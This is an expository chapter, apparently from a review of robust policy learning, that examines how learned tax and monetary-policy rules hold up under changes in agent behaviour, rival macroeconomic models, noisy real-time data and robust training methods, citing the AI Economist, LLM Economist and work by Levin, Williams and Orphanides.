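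The small test game shows how a near-equilibrium can harm the planner. Two agents move around a four-by-four grid while the planner only watches and collects a payoff. The game's single Nash equilibrium (where neither agent gains by changing its behaviour alone) is good for the planner and bad for both agents. As $\varepsilon$ rose, the agents began to cooperate, which helped them and hurt the planner. Firms that keep prices high together behave similarly, and a planner trained only against competing firms would never encounter such firms in training. *Robust Policy Design in Agent-Based Simulators using Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Agrawal, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) instead trains against adversaries that change the economy's dynamics.

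### The tax experiment

Zhao and colleagues trained tax policies in Gather-Trade-Build with four agents whose risk aversion $\eta$ was 0.23. They then tested each policy on agents with an $\eta$ of 0.11, 0.19 or 0.27. Agents receive a small bonus during training for acting at random. For two further tests, the researchers made the agents noisier by raising this bonus from 0.025 to 0.25 and then to 2.5. The test agents, like the original ones, had learned their behaviour by reinforcement learning.

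Even a small change in $\eta$, from 0.23 to 0.27, can make an agent stop working much sooner. Suppose an agent always earns $w$ coins per unit of labour. With the utility function from the first section, it works until it holds $w^{1/\eta}$ coins, because beyond that point another coin is worth less than the effort of earning it. If $w$ is 3.4, it stops at about 205 coins when $\eta$ is 0.23 and at 93 when $\eta$ is 0.27. In the simulation, social welfare under no taxes fell by a similar proportion, from 326 to 162.

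One of the baselines was the Saez formula, which sets the marginal tax rate at income $z$ to

$$T'(z) = \frac{1 - G(z)}{1 - G(z) + a(z)\,e}$$

Here $e$ is the elasticity of income, and $a(z)$ is larger when few people earn much more than $z$. $G(z)$ is the value society places on an extra dollar for people earning more than $z$, relative to an extra dollar for the average person. If $G$ is 0.4 and $a$ is 2, an elasticity of 0.25 gives a tax rate of 55% and an elasticity of 1 gives 23%. With $G = 0$ and $a = 1$, the formula becomes $1/(1+e)$, the revenue-maximising rate from the flat-tax example. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, object that the formula treats the elasticity as fixed, although it can shift when tax rates change, and that it ignores effects between tax brackets.

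The table shows social welfare, with error margins, for each tax in six populations, with one column per population. Scores are comparable only within a column because some populations earn far more than others under any tax. A tax's shortfall is the percentage by which it fell below the best score in a column, and the last column gives each tax's largest shortfall across the six populations.

| Tax | η = 0.23 (training) | η = 0.11 | η = 0.19 | η = 0.27 | Noise 0.25 | Noise 2.5 | Largest shortfall |
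|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 326 ± 1 | 527 ± 2 | 427 ± 1 | 162 ± 1 | 248 ± 2 | 112 ± 0 | 23% |
| US federal, 2018 | 335 ± 8 | 637 ± 5 | 497 ± 2 | 150 ± 2 | 270 ± 1 | 121 ± 0 | 21% |
| Saez | 381 ± 1 | 597 ± 3 | 487 ± 4 | 189 ± 1 | 265 ± 0 | 127 ± 0 | 13% |
| AI Economist | 386 ± 2 | 628 ± 5 | 515 ± 1 | 123 ± 13 | 267 ± 0 | 129 ± 1 | 35% |
| Robust policy | 375 ± 9 | 646 ± 6 | 514 ± 12 | 164 ± 9 | 266 ± 2 | 131 ± 2 | 13% |
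| AI Economist trained on the column's own agents | 386 ± 2 | 683 ± 7 | 543 ± 6 | 137 ± 10 | 263 ± 0 | 135 ± 1 | 28% |

The original AI Economist did worse than no taxes when the agents were slightly more risk-averse than in training. It beat Saez by 31 at an $\eta$ of 0.11, by 28 at 0.19 and by 5 at 0.23, but trailed it by 66 at 0.27. Its advantage over Saez therefore disappears just above the training value. Its ranking did not fall when the agents were less risk-averse than in training, so it is safer for a modeller to overestimate people's risk aversion than to underestimate it.

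Zhao and colleagues claim that the robust policy scores within a standard error of the best policy on every type of agent, but their table contradicts this. At 0.27, the robust policy scores 164 ± 9, far below Saez's 189 ± 1. The margins just touch in the training column and don't meet in any other, although they come close in the two noise columns.

The claim is also stricter than it needs to be, because in three of the five test columns the best policy had trained on that column's own agents, which a real government could not do. Compared with the other four taxes, the robust policy was best or tied in four of the six columns, slightly behind the federal tax in one, and well behind the Saez formula at 0.27. Adversarial training cut the AI Economist's largest shortfall from 35% to 13%, but the Saez formula matched that without any adversarial training.

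The paper describes the Saez tax as adaptive. If it recalculates its rates from the incomes of the people being taxed, that may explain its success at 0.27. The 15% gain in the abstract seems to compare the robust policy with no taxes in the training economy (375 to 326). At 0.27, the same comparison gives a gain of 1%, well within the error.

### How the researchers chose the runs

For each method, Zhao and colleagues trained nine models, dropped the six worst evaluation runs because some runs failed to stabilise, and reported the average of the other three. If the scores of nine runs follow a normal distribution, the best three average about one standard deviation above the true mean. This selection barely changes the score of a fixed tax, whose runs all score nearly the same, but it can considerably raise the score of a learned policy. A government could not discard the reforms that turned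 out badly, so the reported scores may overstate how well a learned policy would do in practice.

The robust method had a further advantage when $\eta$ was 0.27. The researchers took its nine models from 15 candidates, which they ranked by performance in a validation economy with that value of $\eta$, and they also chose $\varepsilon$ by validation reward. The agents at 0.27 were therefore less new to the robust method than to the others, but its policy still scored 25 below Saez there.

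The value of $\varepsilon$ is hard to interpret. It is −30 in the paper's table and 30 in the appendix, though the appendix says it came from a list of values between 0 and −40. An agent that acts independently of the others can't have negative regret, since it could always keep its current behavior. We therefore can't read this $\varepsilon$ as the amount of utility the agents were willing to sacrifice, and a government can't use it to judge how irrational its citizens could be before the policy fails.

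### When the training is at fault

Training with the wrong agents doesn't fully explain the AI Economist's score of 123 at 0.27, because the same method scored only 137 there after training with the right ones. The correction narrowed its gap to Saez from 66 to 52, but the error margins are wide enough that even this improvement could be chance.

The retrained planner could have scored about 162 by setting every tax rate to zero. It scored less, so the training failed to find a better policy that was available to it. Two-level training is unstable, and this may do more harm when agents work little and a bad tax can easily stop them working altogether, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

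When a learned policy fails on new agents, the tester should train another policy on those agents before drawing conclusions. If the new policy does much better, the original failed because it was trained on the wrong simulated people. If the new policy also loses to a simple baseline, better data about people would not have helped much, and the tester should improve the training method first.

A second experiment supports the robust method more clearly. Three agents and a planner each chose among seven positions in a game with random payoffs that ran for 500 steps. Zhao and colleagues tested planners on agents with the original rewards, risk-averse agents and agents that wanted to hurt the planner. With an $\varepsilon$ of 50, the robust planner was within the error margins of the best planner on all five types of agent. But the margins were wide (221 ± 81 with the original agents), and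 the researchers kept only 10 of 20 training seeds for each method. The robust planner also scored about twice as much as the ordinary planner on the ordinary planner's own training agents, so part of its advantage may have come from better training rather than from protection against unfamiliar behaviour.

### Simulated people made from language models

All the test agents in these experiments maximise some formula, and so do the agents in much larger simulators. *TaxAI*, by Mi, Xia and colleagues, simulates up to 10,000 households and calibrates them with real data. The households differ in productivity and initial wealth, but each one maximises the same function of consumption and working hours, with one parameter for risk aversion and one for how readily people change their hours. A tester could vary those two parameters, but the households would still never act out of habit or resentment.

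Some researchers now use a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, to make each simulated person's decisions. In Karten and colleagues' simulator, each of the 100 workers has a description, such as "a 32-year-old entrepreneur" who dislikes high taxes, and the workers' skills follow the distribution of US incomes in 2023. Each worker chooses how many hours to work. Another copy of the model acts as the planner and adjusts tax rates based on earlier results, without changing its weights. In one version, the workers also judge whether they are satisfied with their taxes, and dissatisfied workers lose a fixed amount of utility.

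In the paper's results, the planner's tax schedule produced lower social welfare than the Saez schedule, although the abstract reports the opposite. With the seven US tax brackets, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93% over current federal rates, while the Saez schedule raised it by 114%. The Saez schedule also did better in a simpler version with three brackets. The researchers found the seven-bracket "Saez" schedule by trying changes to the planner's schedule and keeping the best, so its lead mainly shows that the planner's search had stopped too early.

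Part of the 93% gain comes from a language model reporting that it is satisfied, so the figure is not a forecast for the United States. One representative worker began with a dissatisfaction penalty of roughly 30,000 units of utility, which had almost disappeared by the end. The planner had learned which tax rates a particular model reports being satisfied with when it plays an entrepreneur or a teacher, but real entrepreneurs may be dissatisfied with those rates. The workers also get strong hints about how much to work. One sample prompt includes the message that the worker's utility fell when it worked less, and that it therefore needs to work more. Such hints push the workers towards optimal behaviour, although the purpose of using language models was to make them behave more like humans.

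As with calibration to an income distribution, plausible totals under one policy are weak evidence of how households would respond to another. In *EconAI*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) give language-model households a memory and an index of economic confidence, and report more plausible inflation and unemployment than older simulators produce. But a formula written by the researchers determines how confidence changes work and spending.

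Direct comparisons with people are more informative. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reviews work on classic economic games in which a language model's answer was, on average, more typical of humans than a randomly chosen person's answer. A model can do well on this measure without reproducing the variation in people's answers. Suppose 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B. A model that always chooses A gives a more typical answer than a random person in 40% of comparisons, while one random person gives a more typical answer than another in only 24%. The model scores higher than a person would, even though it never chooses B.

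Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, found this lack of variety in recent models. They asked models how 1,000 US households would change their spending if their future earnings rose or fell by 10%. All but two of the language models did worse than uniform random guessing at matching the spread of human answers. In a job-choice experiment, people moved gradually from one job to the other as the wage gap changed, whereas the language models switched abruptly.

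If simulated people all switch behaviour at the same threshold, a planner looking for the cheapest effective policy may choose one that is too weak for real people. Suppose a government offers an hourly subsidy to workers who accept an unpopular shift. Every simulated worker accepts at $2. Real workers' thresholds also average $2, but they follow a logistic distribution with a scale of $1. A subsidy of $2.10 would then persuade every simulated worker but only about 52% of real ones, and persuading 90% of real workers would take $4.20. A modeller who compared only the average thresholds would miss this difference, because both averages are $2.

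Saxena and colleagues also tested *decision models*, which give a probability for each option in a fixed list instead of writing text. The best ones reproduced the gradual shift between jobs and came closer to the human spread in all three of the study's settings. In the economic games, they were worse than language models at matching the most common human answer. They may suit large simulations because they are about ten times as fast as the fastest language model tested. However, the researchers removed an estimated 25–30% of inattentive human participants from the job-choice data before making the comparison, and a real subsidy has to work on inattentive people as well.

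Whether language models are too rational or not rational enough seems to depend on the task. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes one study in which language models traded assets close to their fundamental value and produced smaller bubbles than human traders. Another study found that the models had limited rationality similar to that of humans. A tester therefore can't apply one standard correction to all language-model agents.

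These agents may also fail to adapt as people do over several years. According to *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026), they reason with a fixed model and don't learn new strategies that they keep for the rest of the simulation. A language model's training text may explain that bunching income can save tax, as the AI Economist's agents discovered, but the model is less likely to produce a new strategy for reducing a tax that nobody has tried.

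The evidence for policies tuned on language-model agents is therefore weaker than Zhao and colleagues' evidence, even though the agents are more lifelike. Karten and colleagues used the same eight-billion-parameter model for every worker and for the planner, and they acknowledge that a larger or smaller model could change the welfare results. A basic behavioural test would freeze the final tax schedule and compare it with the Saez tax using workers from several other model families, reworded worker descriptions, and reinforcement-learning agents with several levels of risk aversion. If the schedule no longer outperforms the Saez tax when the workers run on a different model, there is little point in trying it on human participants.

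## Testing the policy in rival models and on noisy data

The tests described so far change the numbers or the people in the simulator but keep most of its equations, so a mechanism that nobody thought to include stays missing in every run. A tester can go further by running the frozen policy in a rival model, which other researchers built on different assumptions about the same economy. Monetary economists have tested interest-rate rules this way for decades.

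A policy that withstands errors in one model's parameters can still fail in a model with different equations. *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models* (Levin and Williams, 2003) discusses interest rate rules that the economist Marc Giannoni designed to withstand parameter error. Giannoni started from a standard model in which households and firms look ahead, took the range for its parameters from published standard errors, and searched for rules that would do well across that range. His rules change the interest rate gradually and persistently. In a rival model of the US economy, where people form their expectations from past inflation, such rules cause swings in inflation and output that grow without limit. Levin and Williams conclude that sampling error in the parameters is a small source of uncertainty compared with the choice of equations.

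*Monetary Policy Under Uncertainty in Micro-Founded Macroeconometric Models* (Levin, Onatski and colleagues, 2005) shows the same contrast. A simple rule that stabilised wage inflation held up very well when the model's parameters were varied. But the best policy depended heavily on how the model described wage-setting, and varying the parameters over any range would not have revealed this.

### How a good rule becomes explosive

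A two-equation economy is enough to show what goes wrong. Let $\pi$ be inflation and $i$ the interest rate, both measured as distances from their normal levels. People look only at the past, and inflation falls if last quarter's interest rate was above last quarter's inflation:

$$\pi_t = \pi_{t-1} - b\,(i_{t-1} - \pi_{t-1})$$

The central bank carries over a share $\rho$ of last quarter's interest rate and reacts to inflation with strength $\alpha$:

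$$i_t = \rho\, i_{t-1} + (1-\rho+\alpha)\,\pi_t$$

Each quarter's inflation and interest rate are a linear function of the previous quarter's, and the determinant of that function is $\rho(1+b)$. If the determinant is above 1, the economy is unstable whatever the value of $\alpha$. With $b = 0.1$, the bank must therefore keep $\rho$ below 0.91. If it chooses $\rho = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the swings grow by about 5% a quarter and double roughly every three and a half years.

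With $\rho = 1$, the bank keeps raising the interest rate while inflation is above target. The rate is then at its highest when inflation gets back to the target, so it pushes inflation well below the target. The same then happens in the other direction.

This persistence helps when people look ahead, because they know that a small rise in the interest rate will be followed by others. They cut their spending at once, so the bank has to do less. Varying the parameters of a forward-looking model would never reveal the danger, because the people in it react in advance at every setting.

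### Moving interest-rate rules between models

*Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 1999) compared rules in four models of the US economy, including the Federal Reserve staff's own. *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 2003) added a small theoretical model with two equations. The four larger models all reproduced the persistence of US inflation and output to within sampling error, so past data gave little reason to prefer one. But their responses to a change in the interest rate were quite different. Inflation responded most strongly after three quarters in one model and after nine in another.

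The central bank in the 2003 study minimises

$$L = \text{Var}(\pi) + \lambda\,\text{Var}(y)$$

where $y$ is the output gap, the percentage by which output differs from the level the economy can sustain, and $\lambda$ is the importance of stable output relative to stable inflation. The researchers also limited how much the interest rate could jump from quarter to quarter. They considered rules of the form

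$$i_t = \rho\, i_{t-1} + (1-\rho)(r^* + \text{E}_t\pi_{t+\theta}) + \alpha(\text{E}_t\pi_{t+\theta} - \pi^*) + \beta\,\text{E}_t y_{t+\kappa}$$

where $r^*$ is the average real interest rate, $\pi^*$ the inflation target, and $\text{E}_t$ a forecast made in quarter $t$. For each model, they found the three coefficients and two forecast horizons ($\theta$ and $\kappa$) with the lowest loss. Then they ran the resulting rule, unchanged, in the other four models.

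The table gives the results for $\lambda = 1/3$. Each figure is the percentage by which a rule's loss exceeds the benchmark for that column's model. The benchmark is the loss under the best rule that uses no forecasts and moves the interest rate no more sharply.

| Rule optimised for | Two-equation | Fuhrer–Moore | Fed staff | Orphanides–Wieland | Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-equation | 0 | 174 | 33 | 5 | 14 |
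| Fuhrer–Moore | 831 | −1 | 5 | 27 | 12 |
| Fed staff | 85 | 6 | −5 | 2 | 2 |
| Orphanides–Wieland | 81 | 27 | 0 | −3 | 5 |
| Taylor | 10 | 22 | 17 | 20 | 0 |

### Reading a cross-model table

Each row shows how one rule performs if the economy differs from the one its designer assumed. The Fuhrer–Moore rule is excellent in its own model and quite good in three others, but its loss in the two-equation model is more than nine times that of the best simple rule. The rule from Taylor's model is never more than 22% worse than the best simple rule. A central bank that did not know which model was right would have good reason to prefer it, even though it is not the best rule in any model other than Taylor's.

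A column shows how hard it is for imported rules to do well in a model. Three of the four do badly in the two-equation model, but Levin and Williams point out that this model's economy is rather calm, so a large percentage can correspond to a small absolute loss. As a yardstick, they note that the actual US loss was about 125% higher in the 1970s than in the 1990s, with equal weights on inflation and output and half as much weight on interest-rate changes. They would accept a rule 25% or even 50% worse than the best, but not one much more than 100% worse.

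Some cells in such tables contain no number because the rule produces *multiple equilibria*, which means it doesn't determine a single outcome and inflation can rise merely because people expect it to. The researchers checked ten rules from earlier work, several of them by central-bank analysts, and eight had this problem in at least one model. Whether a rule has the problem can also depend on the weights used to optimise it. The rule optimised for Taylor's model with $\lambda = 1$ produces multiple equilibria in the two-equation model, while the one optimised with $\lambda = 1/3$ is only 10% worse than the best rule for that model.

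These percentages measure regret. Someone deciding whether to adopt a learned policy also needs a row for the current policy, because a rule that is 60% worse than the best may still be better than the current one.

Testers can get the models from the Macroeconomic Model Data Base, an online archive that Volker Wieland and others have built up in Frankfurt. It contains well over a hundred published models in a common format. Inflation, the output gap and the interest rate are defined the same way in each, so a user can enter one rule and compare the results across all of them. The archive is designed for linear rules, so someone testing a neural network would have to approximate it with a linear rule or solve each model again with the network in it. A forward-looking model has to be solved again for each new policy because people's behaviour in it depends on what they expect the policy to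 do next.

### Why simple rules travelled better

In their 1999 study, Levin and colleagues favoured rules in which inflation and output determine the *change* in the interest rate. They found that such a rule performed close to the best attainable when moved from one model to any of the other three. Rules that responded to more variables or to more past values brought only small gains in their own model and typically did poorly in the others.

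Complicated rules lose more because their additional coefficients fit details that differ between models. Consistent with this, when Levin and Williams optimised rules for the average of three models, going from three coefficients to six made almost no difference if the central bank cared about output. A neural network has thousands of weights that can fit the details of a single simulator, so it should be more exposed to this problem than any rule in these studies.

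Simplicity alone, however, does not make a rule transfer well. Every rule in the table has just three coefficients and two horizons, yet most of them fail in at least one model. Rules can also be too simple. When Levin and colleagues removed the response to the output gap, the best remaining rule for the Fed staff's model had more than twice the comparison rule's loss, even in that model. The rules that transferred well reacted to inflation no more than about a year ahead, responded to the current output gap, and carried over much of last quarter's interest rate. One of them raises the interest rate by 0.4 points for each point of expected inflation above target and by another 0.4 for each point of output gap. With $\lambda = 1/3$, it is at most 16% worse than the comparison rule in all five models. That result depends on the bank's goal. If the bank cares only about inflation, the same rule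 is 379% worse in one of the models.

A wrong model can harm a policy that uses forecasts in two ways, through the policy's coefficients and through the forecasts themselves. The forecasts in the table come from the true model, which assumes that the central bank's staff understand the economy better than the rule's designer did. In a further test, the researchers took the forecasts from the designer's model instead. With $\lambda = 1$, the Orphanides–Wieland rule's excess loss in Taylor's model then rose from 3% to 32%, though in a few other cases the wrong forecasts happened to help. The 32% figure is more relevant to a learned policy, because anything the network has learned about where the economy is heading comes from its training simulator.

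### When all the models share an error

All four models in the 1999 study assume that people have rational expectations, meaning that they forecast as well as the model allows. The models also assume that prices adjust slowly and that monetary policy does not affect output in the long run. The economist Thomas Sargent objected that the comforting results might only reflect how similar the models were.

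He was largely right. Levin and Williams tested rules in three models that differ much more from one another: one purely forward-looking, one purely backward-looking and one in between. Every optimal policy from the forward-looking model caused explosive instability in the backward-looking model. Simple rules from the intermediate model did the same in most cases. Like the rules that had passed the 1999 test, they carry over nearly all of last quarter's interest rate.

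The researchers then measured each model's *fault tolerance*, which is how slowly the loss rises as one coefficient moves away from its best value. A single rule can work in every model only if the tolerable ranges overlap. The ranges for $\rho$ did overlap, since losses in the backward-looking model stayed tolerable up to about 0.75, and values that low raised losses only a little in the others. With half as much weight on output as on inflation, a compromise rule came within 21% of the best policy in each model. When only inflation and steady interest rates counted, the models required very different responses to the output gap, and no simple rule did well in all three.

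None of these three models contains a bank that can fail, so their agreement is no evidence about how a rule would perform in a banking crisis. Adding ten more models without such banks wouldn't help. A tester should therefore choose models that differ in their assumptions. For a tax policy, a sensible set might include a model in which people hide income, another in which high earners move abroad, and an agent-based model in which workers can lose their jobs. The published results should list the assumptions that all the models still share, because the policy has not been tested against errors in them.

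### Policy advice from the figures of the day

In all these comparisons, the central bank knows the current state of the economy exactly. Orphanides (1997), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, a working paper that became a widely cited article in 2001, examined what happens when it doesn't. He used the rule that John Taylor had proposed in 1993:

$$R = 1 + 1.5\,\pi + 0.5\,y$$

For example, if inflation is 3% and output is 2% below its sustainable level, the rule recommends an interest rate of 4.5%. Taylor had shown that the rule matched the Federal Reserve's decisions from 1987 to 1992 surprisingly well, but he used data published after those decisions.

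Orphanides calculated the recommended rate for each quarter from the forecasts that the Fed's staff had prepared for its meetings at the time, and again from the data available in late 1994. The difference between the two had a standard deviation of 0.58 percentage points and reached almost 2 points. Quarterly changes in the Fed's actual interest rate had a standard deviation of 0.54 points. Data revisions alone could therefore change the recommended rate by as much as the Fed typically changed its actual rate in a quarter.

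The errors took a long time to disappear. Four quarters later, the recommendation for a given quarter had changed by up to 1.7 points, and the standard deviation of these changes was 0.67 points. Waiting for the first official figures wouldn't have solved the problem, because the estimated output gap was still changing substantially a year after the quarter ended.

Revised data can also give a false picture of what a central bank was trying to do. With revised data, the Fed's interest rate in 1992 was lower than Taylor's rule recommended, and observers explained this as a deliberate response to strains in the financial system. With the figures available in 1992, which showed a much weaker recovery, the rate was higher than the rule recommended. Orphanides also used revised data to estimate how strongly the Fed responded to inflation, and found a response about as strong as in Taylor's rule.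 The same equation gave a much weaker response with the original data, and only equations that used forecasts three or four quarters ahead gave a similarly strong one. A baseline policy fitted to past decisions using revised data may therefore be one the central bank never followed.

Orphanides (2002) later argued that even the Fed's decisions in the 1970s were consistent with the active, forward-looking rules that economists now recommend. If he is right, following a well-designed rule did not prevent that decade's inflation in the United States.

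### How to run a noise test

Noise can change which policy is better, as well as making both worse. Suppose the economy suffers shocks with a standard deviation of 1, and the central bank observes each shock with an independent error of standard deviation $\sigma$. If it offsets a share $k$ of what it observes, the remaining variance is

$$(1-k)^2 + k^2\sigma^2$$

A policy trained on exact figures learns $k = 1$. When $\sigma$ is zero, this removes the shock entirely, while a cautious baseline with $k = 0.5$ leaves a variance of 0.25. But the learned policy's loss grows four times as fast with $\sigma^2$, so it does worse than the baseline once $\sigma$ exceeds 0.58. The best share is $1/(1+\sigma^2)$, which shrinks as noise increases but never reaches zero, so the policy should always respond to the figures at least a little.

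A full test has four parts:

1. Replay past data. Give the policy the figures that were available in each quarter, then the revised ones, and compare its decisions. St. Louis Fed (2001) describes a data set that Croushore and Stark built for this kind of work, which records the main US series as they stood at each date.
2. Add errors in the simulator. Estimate their size and persistence from past revisions, and apply them only to what the policy observes. The simulated people should still respond to true conditions, and the tester should calculate welfare from true values.
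3. Delay the observations, so that the policy sees last quarter's output instead of this quarter's. If official statisticians would have revised the older figures by then, revise them in the simulation too.
4. Repeat the second part with white noise, meaning errors of the same size that are independent from one quarter to the next.

The replay uses real errors, but it can only show how they change the policy's decisions, because the historical data do not change in response to the policy. Simulated errors show the effect on welfare, but the results depend on a statistical model of the revisions. A tester needs both tests and should run the baseline through them too.

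White noise on its own is too easy a test, because a policy can average it away. If errors have a standard deviation of 1, their average over eight quarters has a standard deviation of 0.35 when they are independent, but 0.88 when 90% of each quarter's error carries over to the next. Judging by Orphanides' figures, real errors seem closer to the persistent kind. Between 1987 and 1992, the output gap averaged −1.25% in the original estimates and −0.23% in the 1994 data, a difference of about one point. Independent errors with a standard deviation of one point would typically have averaged out to about 0.2 points over those 24 quarters. A policy that copes with white noise but not with persistent errors of the same size is probably relying on averaging.

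### What learned policies have shown so far

Reinforcement-learning researchers have published few results of this kind for monetary policy. The most relevant are in *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning* (Hinterlang and Tänzer, 2021), the Bundesbank study described earlier. When a neural network represented the economy, the study's nonlinear interest-rate rules reduced the central bank's loss by over 43%. That calculation assumes the fitted equations would have stayed the same under the new rules, which is the assumption Lucas criticized.

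Hinterlang and Tänzer also compared their rules across DSGE models and report that this "indicates robustness of the optimized rules". A comparison across models is much better evidence than another run in the fitted economy, though its strength depends on how varied the models are. If they were all forward-looking, the comparison would have the weakness that Sargent found in the 1999 study. A replay of past data would be easy to add, since Orphanides reconstructed the data for the first years of their sample.

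Comparing learning algorithms within one model can't replace testing their policies in different models. Stanford researchers including Sheryl Chen (2025) compare nine reinforcement-learning approaches with the Taylor rule and some naive baselines, all in one linear model fitted to US data. This can identify the algorithm that performs best in that model. But all nine learned from the same equations, so any error in those equations affects every policy in the comparison.

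In *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model*, a Bank of England working paper, Chen, Cont and colleagues (2025) replace the rational agents of a DSGE model with neural networks that learn by trial and error. These networks represent the people in the economy, so the paper does not test a learned policy. It does provide a rival model for such a test, one that differs only in how people form expectations. An earlier version (2021) notes that interest-rate rules may be stable with rational agents but not with learning ones, or the reverse.

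One of the Bank of England results is also relevant to the cells without numbers in a cross-model table. Chen and colleagues find that their agents can learn every equilibrium of the model they study, including those that are unstable under simpler kinds of learning. A tester should therefore not dismiss multiple equilibria in the hope, which economists have sometimes held, that they matter less in practice because people could not learn to reach all of them.

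The most direct attempt to test learned policies on unfamiliar models has no results yet. In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) connect a small language model to six economic simulators, where it reads the state of the economy and chooses policy actions. They ask whether a policy trained in some simulators keeps its value in others held out of training. They hypothesize that training on several models helps but cannot remove misspecification. In the tables for the learned policies, the result cells are still marked "TBD". The measured figures come from checks that the simulators work and from trials of actions the researchers chose by hand.

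In those trials, a modest interest-rate cut during a simulated recession raised the measured loss from 216 to 248. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to their short scoring horizon, which includes the harm from an action but ends before most of the benefit arrives. This delay differs between models, so a comparison that uses a short horizon could make a sound policy look bad in a model whose economy responds slowly.

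The planned test has two strengths. Every policy will face the same shocks from the same starting points, and the researchers intend to report results for each simulator and the worst case as well as averages. The choice of simulators is less convincing. One of the six is a variant of another, so training on one and testing on the other would reveal little. The real-business-cycle model has an "output stabilizer" instead of an interest rate, so a poor score there for a policy trained to set interest rates could mean that the policy depends on wrong equations, or only that it wasn't trained to use that instrument.

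## Training a policy to withstand simulator error

A policy that fails in a perturbed simulator or a rival model may still be worth improving. The modeller can retrain it on many possible economies, so that the algorithm has to find one policy that does reasonably well in all of them. The resulting policy depends heavily on how the modeller combines welfare across those economies into a single score.

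### One tax rate for two economies

In the flat-tax example, revenue is $t(1-t)^e$. Suppose the modeller believes the elasticity $e$ is equally likely to be 0.25 or 1, and the government has to choose one tax rate without knowing which is true. If it knew $e$, it could collect up to 0.535 when $e$ is 0.25 and 0.250 when $e$ is 1.

| What the training maximises | Tax rate | Revenue if $e$ = 0.25 | Revenue if $e$ = 1 | Average revenue | Smallest share of the attainable revenue |
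|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue at $e$ = 0.25 only | 80% | 0.535 | 0.160 | 0.347 | 64% |
| Average revenue | 68% | 0.511 | 0.218 | 0.365 | 87% |
| Smallest share of the attainable revenue | 64% | 0.496 | 0.230 | 0.363 | 92% |
| Lowest revenue | 50% | 0.420 | 0.250 | 0.335 | 79% |

Revenue is lower when $e$ is 1 at every rate, so a planner that maximises the lowest revenue ignores the other economy and gives up a fifth of what it could collect there. Maximising average revenue favours the low-elasticity economy, because more money is at stake there. The 64% rate minimises the largest proportional regret, meaning the share of attainable revenue lost. (Using absolute regret, as in earlier sections, would give a rate of about 67%.) Moving from 68% to 64% reduces average revenue by less than half a per cent, so protection against a bad outcome can cost very little.

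### Domain randomisation

In domain randomisation, the modeller chooses a probability distribution $P$ over the simulator's parameters $\theta$, draws new values before each training run, and lets the algorithm maximise average welfare:

$$\max_p \; \text{E}_{\theta \sim P}\,[W(p, S_\theta)]$$

The rest of the training loop stays the same, so this is the easiest method to add to existing code. The posterior from a Bayesian calibration is a natural choice for $P$. Trott and colleagues listed domain randomisation among the techniques that could make learned policies more robust, but they trained their pandemic policies with only the fitted responses.

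Most of the extra computation in an economic simulator comes from the agents. People with an elasticity of 1 should react differently from people with an elasticity of 0.25, so the agents would have to relearn their behaviour after every draw. A modeller can avoid this by giving the drawn parameters to the agents' networks as inputs, much as Evans and colleagues do with the tax parameters. One network then learns the behaviour of many different populations. The planner must not receive these inputs, because a real government does not know them.

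A policy with memory can do better than any rate in the table. If it charges 68% in the first year, revenue is either 0.511 or 0.218, which reveals the elasticity. From the second year on, it can charge the best rate for the economy it is in, and average revenue rises to 0.392. Domain randomisation can teach a policy to experiment like this because experimenting raises its average revenue across the simulators. Training in a single simulator doesn't reward experimenting, because the elasticity is always the same.

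Economies with large rewards also dominate the average, so training favours them even if the modeller cares equally about all economies. In the tax example, dividing each economy's revenue by the most that economy could yield, and then averaging, lowers the best rate from 68% to 61%.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* reports a worse failure in a simulated running robot, whose policy was trained with randomly varied mass and friction. The policy learned to run well only at low friction, so it did poorly even over the range it had trained on. Policies trained by another method scored higher over that range, so a better average was possible. On a separate test set, the randomised policy scored 3,656 and an ordinary one scored 5,592. A modeller should therefore compare a randomised policy with an ordinary one before assuming that it is more robust.

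### Robust decision processes

A robust Markov decision process replaces the distribution with an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{U}$, which contains every economy the modeller considers possible. How probable each one is makes no difference:

$$\max_p \min_{M \in \mathcal{U}} W(p, M)$$

To solve the problem, the modeller specifies a set of possible transition probabilities $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ for each state $s$ and action $a$. The algorithm then starts from a guess of the value $V$ of each state and repeatedly updates it:

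$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V(s') \Big]$$

This is dynamic programming with a minimisation inside every update. The minimisation accounts for most of the extra computation. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) describe one method, in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, that requires solving a separate optimisation problem each time. The modeller also needs the sets, and *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* points out that they are not given when the simulator was learned from data.

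The update is also more pessimistic than it looks, because it chooses the worst transition separately for each state. Suppose a subsidy gains 3 in a boom year and loses 1 in a slump year according to one theory, and the reverse according to another. If half of all years are slumps, the subsidy gains an average of 1 a year under either theory. But the update applies the first theory in slumps and the second in booms, so it calculates a loss of 1 every year and rejects the subsidy, even though the subsidy is worthwhile under both theories.

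### Hansen and Sargent's robust control

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought robust control from engineering into economics. They start from one fitted model $S$ and let an imaginary opponent replace it with a worse model $M$, at a price:

$$\max_p \min_M \; \big[ W(p,M) + \tau\, D(M \,\|\, S) \big]$$

Here $D$ is relative entropy, which measures how easily data from $M$ would reveal that $S$ is wrong. The opponent minimizes the total, so it chooses errors that are damaging and hard to detect. The larger the penalty $\tau$, the closer the opponent stays to the fitted model.

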